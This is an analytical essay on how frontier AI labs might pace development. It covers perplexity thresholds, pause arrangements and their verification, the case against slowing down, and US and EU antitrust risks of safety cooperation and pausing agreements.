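Perplexity's most serious weakness is that it measures only the base model produced by pretraining. Much of a modern model's ability comes from later stages, in which it learns to reason at length and use tools. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki lists this among the measure's limitations. thezvi observes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 might have allowed nearly all of the progress made between the two models.

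In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure the effect using open models. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capabilities index still rose 52% as fast as among the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading labs, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, because labs that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

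The scale is also hard to interpret, because no model can predict text perfectly and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If that score were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.94 would remove about an eighth of the avoidable error, while a fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half. Evenly spaced limits could therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability. thezvi also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test text is small.

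Perplexity would probably work better as a warning than as a limit on its own. If a planned model's predicted score passed an agreed point, the developer would have to run a wider set of tests before training or using it. OpenAI and Pachocki propose combining perplexity with other measurements. thezvi wants every lab to publish its scores even if they can't yet be compared between labs, because changes between one lab's models are already informative. He criticises Anthropic for preferring capability tests without naming one.

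### Pausing alone, together or under inspection

A company can pause by itself, pause on condition that its rivals do, or accept a joint limit that someone verifies. The amount of monitoring increases sharply:

| Arrangement | Example | What someone has to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| One company pauses | OpenAI's pause in September 2026 | Whether the work has stopped, or has moved to another team or model |
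| Each pauses if the others do | A pausing agreement as Alaga and Schuett describe it | The test result that starts the pause, what every company has stopped, and when each resumes |
| All accept a verified limit | A perplexity limit or a compulsory waiting period | Every large training run, later training, which models do research, and any undeclared computing power |

A company can pause alone without anyone's agreement, and outsiders need to check the pause only if they want to rely on it. But rivals can use the time to catch up, so these pauses tend to be short and to end when the company has fixed its own problem.

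A conditional pause protects a company from being left behind, but somebody has to begin. In one form, a company publicly promises to stop if named rivals stop too. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks him to say clearly whether he would support a pause that included everybody. With a clear yes, other companies and governments would at least know what they would get in return for stopping.

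A verified limit offers the best protection against cheating, but it needs inspectors who can see almost everything. If a company has a million chips and an evaluator can account for 95% of their use, the remaining 50,000 could still train a powerful model. A waiting period would also require records of which model wrote which piece of research code. thezvi thinks even the labs that let evaluators in haven't fully delivered the employee-like access they promised, partly because the labs have trade secrets to protect.

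### The case against slowing down

Slowing down AI development could delay medical cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to help cure many more diseases. If he is right, people would die because of a year's delay. He argues that the benefits will still come if companies slow down for a while, whereas a catastrophe could be irreversible. That is a reasonable trade-off if the delay reduces the risk, so a pause would be hard to justify if companies spent it waiting instead of doing safety research.

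Many opponents doubt that enough companies would take part. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, two days after the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Google restricted access at first and may have planned the launch long before, but customers who had been waiting for OpenAI's model had an alternative. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang oppose a slowdown, which would reduce chip sales at Huang's company. Still, any agreement that left out Google and Meta would give both a chance to gain on the companies that signed.

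A government could compel them all to take part, but the American government doesn't want to. President Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. Altman hopes to make progress without a new law because the companies that signed the White House accord have already promised to develop standards together, and he thinks a discussion of perplexity could be part of that work. But the accord doesn't cover a slower pace, so agreeing to one would mean adding a much more expensive promise to a voluntary agreement.

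Trump's main concern is China. If Chinese labs were six months behind and kept their pace, a three-month American pause would halve the lead, and a year-long one would put China six months ahead. Amodei accepts that this limits how long American companies can wait. He would protect the lead by tightening chip export controls and restricting Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres, while seeking an agreement with Beijing. thezvi believes the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests. He also doubts that Chinese labs would push far beyond where American labs had stopped, because following a leader is easier than replacing one. Neither man can prove his view, and a short pause is safer than a long one if they are wrong.

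Open models raise a similar problem, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and users can keep improving it. Lehane expects open models from around the world to approach the abilities of today's most capable models, although he says most compete on cost and control. A pause among the leading labs would do little to stop today's dangerous abilities from spreading, but it would delay more dangerous ones and give organisations such as hospitals and power companies more time to strengthen their defences before those became widely available.

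Finally, a company in the lead has a reason to want everyone to stop where they are, since a limit that applied equally to everyone could preserve its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei wrote his September essay, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself.

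Anthropic's delay to its own model is some evidence against this suspicion, since a leader that waits alone gives up part of its lead. A lagging company may also have selfish reasons to support a slowdown, because it would like the leader to wait. Motives therefore can't settle the question. In November, Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, so he and Karpf agree that the companies shouldn't have the final say. Amodei proposes that a qualified public agency set the thresholds, and suggests the American government's testing centre.

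## Is safety cooperation between rivals legal, and whom could it harm?

If frontier companies agreed among themselves to stop at a certain capability threshold, they would be competitors agreeing to hold back their products, and antitrust law treats such agreements harshly. A company that stopped there because Congress required every frontier company to do so would be obeying the law. Most other kinds of safety cooperation carry much less legal risk than a private agreement to stop, although a company's lawyers can rarely promise that they carry none.

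### The American rule

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, since goods promised to one buyer aren't available to another, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. The ban also covers only agreements, so a company that delays a model on its own doesn't violate Section 1.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A few kinds are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering the reasons behind them. These include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output.

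Agreements to limit output belong in the same category as price-fixing because they have much the same effect. Suppose a town's bakers sell 1,000 loaves a day at $3 each. If they agree to bake only 800 and the price rises to $4, they take in $3,200 instead of $3,000 and use less flour. Customers pay more per loaf, even though the bakers never discussed prices.

Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes a 1978 case in which an association of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought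 anything from them.

The companies could also cite a 1984 case in which the Supreme Court weighed the effects of a limit on college football broadcasts instead of automatically ruling it illegal, because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some rules. But the league still lost, and AI companies have sold their models for years without agreeing on a pace.

Customers who win an antitrust case collect three times their loss, and they can collect the full amount from any one of the companies involved. If a slowdown cost 20 million subscribers $10 each, a single lab could owe $600 million. The Justice Department can also prosecute executives, who face up to ten years in prison.

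### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Companies can engage in a concerted practice without promising each other anything. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes, in a discussion of pricing algorithms, that the European Commission can act against an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement. Labs that told each other their release dates could therefore face Commission action even if none agreed to change a date. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

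The third paragraph of the article exempts agreements that meet four conditions:

1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. The agreement restricts competition no more than necessary.
4. Substantial competition remains.

The Commission applied this exemption in 1999 to manufacturers who had agreed to stop making and importing the least efficient washing machines. The agreement reduced choice and removed some of the cheapest models, but the Commission estimated that its environmental benefits were worth more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. Although the manufacturers had over 90% of European sales, the agreement met the fourth condition because they still competed on price and features.

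AI companies could use this precedent to defend a common minimum standard. It fits a slowdown less well, because the washing machine makers withdrew their worst products, whereas a slowdown would delay the labs' best ones.

### Sharing information about threats

Sharing technical warnings is the safest form of cooperation. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, stated that properly designed exchanges of information about cyberattacks were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covers information such as the signs of an attack and the defences against it, which reveals little about a company's prices or plans.

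A lab that sends its rivals a collection of jailbreaks is doing something very similar. The legal risk rises if the lab also tells them that the affected model will launch in March and cost 20% less than the current one. It also rises if the companies decide together how to respond to a threat. For example, labs can tell each other how to recognise someone copying their models, but if they agree to refuse service to a particular customer, that customer could accuse them of a boycott.

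Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, told Semafor that his team monitored information-sharing in AI (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). He declined to comment on the labs' joint work against Chinese copying, but was open to "creative solutions" as long as they didn't protect unlawful collaboration.

### Joint safety research

Joint research usually passes the rule of reason because it can produce knowledge that no single company would pay for. A court would ask whether the partners remain free to do their own research and use what they discover.

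In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay their introduction. It alleged that the companies had agreed that none would install a device before the others. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. AI labs could face a similar accusation if they developed a monitoring method together and agreed that none would introduce a better one before the others.

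When two labs test each other's unreleased models, each learns what the other plans to sell. This carries more legal risk than testing only models already on sale or using an independent evaluator.

### A common testing standard

Common standards help customers compare products, so courts usually judge them by the rule of reason. Companies can most easily defend a standard if its test measures a real danger, outsiders can help write the test, and every developer can take it on the same terms.

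Whether a standard sets a minimum or a maximum also matters. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology that cleans diesel exhaust. Daimler avoided a fine because it had reported the cartel. Some of the carmakers' technical cooperation was lawful, but they had also agreed not to clean the exhaust better than the law required, although the technology allowed it. An AI standard that sets a minimum amount of testing is easier to defend than an understanding that no company will exceed it.

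A minimum testing period is harder to classify, because a rule that every lab must test for two months also delays every product by up to two months. The labs would face less legal risk if they agreed on what a test must establish and let each company meet that standard as fast as it could.

### An agreement to delay models

A joint slowdown carries the greatest legal risk because it closely resembles an agreement to limit output. Felstead applies antitrust law to the pausing schemes that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, even under public pressure, the legal risk is small because the labs have made no agreement. If the labs sign a contract to pause, a court could treat it as illegal per se. A scheme in which each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still stop another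 lab's work.

Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause reliable also make it easier to prosecute. Rivals need to know who has promised what, how to check it, and what happens to a company that breaks its promise. A written contract setting out these terms would also give a plaintiff excellent evidence of an agreement.

Companies can lower their legal risk by agreeing on less. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts an agreement to slow down with an agreement to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. Only the agreement to slow down resembles a cartel, but it is also the only one that guarantees a slower pace.

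Even a public offer can cause legal problems. If a lab announces that it will stop when three named rivals stop, and the rivals announce that they accept, a court might find that they made an agreement even though nobody signed anything.

Customers have already made a version of this argument. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) on behalf of all such subscribers in the United States. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the complaint relies mainly on the public support that Altman, Musk and Hassabis each gave Amodei's essay on pacing within hours of its publication on 12 September. It also cites the open letter that lab employees signed in July. The plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability",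 not to a company slowing down by itself.

The plaintiffs will probably have trouble proving an agreement. Praising a rival's essay isn't a promise to follow it, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that plaintiffs can't proceed by showing only that competitors behaved alike. Google also announced a new frontier model less than three weeks after the essay, which doesn't look like a joint slowdown.

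The subscribers also have to show they lost something. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent case in which consumers claimed that Google's agreements had held back innovation in search. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. The AI subscribers may find a loss easier to show if they can point to a finished model that its developer shelved, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, but they would still have to show that OpenAI shelved it because of an agreement.

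No court appears to have ruled on the case as of early December 2026. Even if the plaintiffs lose, the lawsuit may discourage cooperation, because it shows that a few friendly public statements can get a company sued.

### Existing protections and their gaps

American law already protects some cooperation between competitors:

| Protection | What it does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act (1984, extended in 1993) | Guarantees the rule of reason for joint research. Partners who notify the government within 90 days owe only actual damages, not triple | Agreements on prices, and most limits on the partners' other research |
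| Standards Development Organization Advancement Act (2004) | Gives similar protection to standards bodies with open, balanced procedures and a right of appeal | The companies that take part in the body |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | Exempts exchanges of information about cyber threats from antitrust law while the act is in force | Dangers unrelated to cybersecurity |
| Business review letters and FTC advisory opinions | Tell companies whether the agency expects to challenge a plan | Lawsuits by customers or states |
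| Defense Production Act, section 708 | Gives companies a defence if they take part in a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors | Anything the government hasn't approved in advance |

In the example of the $600 million lawsuit, companies that had registered a joint research project would owe $200 million if the loss arose from that project. But registering a project wouldn't protect a general slowdown, because the act doesn't cover most limits on what the partners do outside the project. Holland & Knight therefore calls the act's protection partial.

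Section 708 is closer to what a slowdown would need. The government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. The attorney general first has to find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The law is meant for national defence, and it is uncertain whether officials could extend it to companies that agree to produce less.

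Companies also used to have general guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC, which published guidelines in 2000 on collaboration between competitors. These included "safety zones" where the agencies would normally leave companies alone. One covered collaborations with no more than 20% of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. The zones excluded agreements that were illegal per se, so they would never have protected a contract to limit output.

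The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the Trump administration opened an inquiry into replacements in February 2026 and that the comment period closed in May. One research centre proposed a safety zone for joint research by companies with up to 25% of the market. A project that included the three or four leading labs would probably exceed that limit, so it would still need individual advice.

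The agencies don't appear to have published new guidelines by early December. Most safety cooperation is still legal without them, but lawyers give more cautious advice because they have to rely on old cases from other fields, such as engineering and football.

### The argument over a waiver

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that some cooperation on pacing would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him asking for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Lehane said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no waiver to talk about safety.

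Amodei and Lehane may both be right, because conversations about jailbreaks and monitoring don't need special permission, but an agreement to delay models might. Much of the public argument confused the two, which let supporters of a waiver present a slowdown as mere conversation and let opponents point out that conversation was already legal.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He stressed that this was his personal opinion. According to Mondaq, he also said the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies wanted rules to keep challengers out.

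Ferguson isn't against issuing guidelines, and had called the withdrawal of the 2000 guidelines a decision made "out of spite and resentment" that left businesses without guidance. His Democratic predecessor, Lina Khan, also opposed an AI exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that genuine cooperation on safety was already legal.

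The Justice Department was more welcoming. Its antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, said on 17 September that the administration was considering whether to update its guidance on cybersecurity to cover AI threats. He said any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting" but that none had asked for one (Nylen, 2026, *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says*).

That changed within weeks. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" for a coordinated slowdown. This goes beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the companies' request "a ruse".

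Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, although many would welcome guidance from the agencies. Several suggested business review letters. One panellist warned against weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all, because agencies might then accept other fashionable social goals as justifications. The Chamber represents businesses and published the answers without names, so the survey is not a reliable measure of expert opinion.

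By early December 2026, the government had not announced a waiver and Congress had not passed an exemption. In a 3 December memo on corporate use of AI, the Justice Department said it would not act as a "general regulator" of the technology (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). The White House accord encourages the companies to meet and develop standards, but it is voluntary and can't change the Sherman Act.

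A waiver from the agencies would have solved only part of the problem, because the Justice Department can promise not to prosecute but can't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that makes companies stop at defined thresholds, because companies that obey a legal requirement aren't conspiring with each other. Amodei's November proposals for legislation would have this advantage over his September request if Congress adopted them.

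### Do common rules protect the biggest companies?

Even a legal agreement can harm people who had no part in making it. Customers may wait longer for better models or pay more for them. Smaller companies may have to follow rules their largest competitors wrote, as Aidan Gomez of Cohere complains.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would "strangle new companies in the cradle" because only rich companies could afford to comply. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some members of Congress had similar worries about a waiver.

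Evidence from European privacy law supports part of this charge. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) studied more than 27,000 websites when the EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation in 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, such as Google and Facebook, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Most of this effect disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

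Membership itself can also be valuable. Members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing could use Claude Mythos Preview while Anthropic withheld it from the public, so security companies outside the project had to compete with rivals that had a much better model. According to aicentral, an analysis published in April argued that the arrangement might violate Section 1. Anthropic's position would be stronger if it published its membership criteria and applied them to its partners' competitors.

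Developers of open models face a different problem, because a standard that required account monitoring would exclude their models, even harmless ones. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close a criminal's account, but the developer of an open model can do neither once people have downloaded it.

A standard could instead measure how much harm someone could do with a model after spending a week trying to remove its safeguards. Open models might still fail more often, but they would fail because they were dangerous.

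A slowdown doesn't necessarily favour the largest companies, either. If only the leaders slowed down, smaller rivals would have time to catch up. The leaders would gain most from a rule that stopped everyone at the same point or made newcomers pass tests that the leaders' existing models never had to take.

### Exemptions, open membership and supervision

One way to avoid harming small developers is to exempt them from the strictest duties, as California's SB 53 does. A threshold based on computing power needs regular updates. If computing costs halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $6 million in eight years, and a rule written for the largest companies would apply to small ones. But a high threshold can miss a small developer with a dangerous model.

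Open membership is another reply, since it gives small companies a seat and a vote to oppose bad rules. But large companies can misuse an open process, as steel companies did in the United States in 1980. Builders run electrical wires through pipes called conduit, which were traditionally made of steel. The National Fire Protection Association, whose safety code most American states and cities follow, was about to approve plastic conduit. Steel companies claimed that plastic was a fire hazard, recruited 230 new members, paid for them to attend the annual meeting and told them how to vote. The association rejected plastic by 394 votes to 390.

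A maker of plastic conduit sued one of the steel companies and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1988. The association had let anyone join but had no effective way to stop one side from buying a majority. An AI standards body could give each group a fixed share of the votes, so the largest labs couldn't outvote open developers, customers and independent researchers by sending more people.

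Government supervision offers further protection from antitrust law, but officials have to actually review the decisions being made. North Carolina's dental board was a state agency, and most of its members were practising dentists. After dentists complained about cheaper competitors, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people without dental licences to stop whitening teeth. The FTC objected, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the board wasn't immune from antitrust law, because practising dentists controlled it and no independent state official supervised its decisions.

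Regulators could apply the same principle to the standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning. If an official with no stake in the industry had to approve its rules and hear appeals, a small developer could challenge a test that seemed designed to exclude it, and the three companies would have a stronger defence in court. Their September plan had no government oversight, so it would provide neither of these protections.
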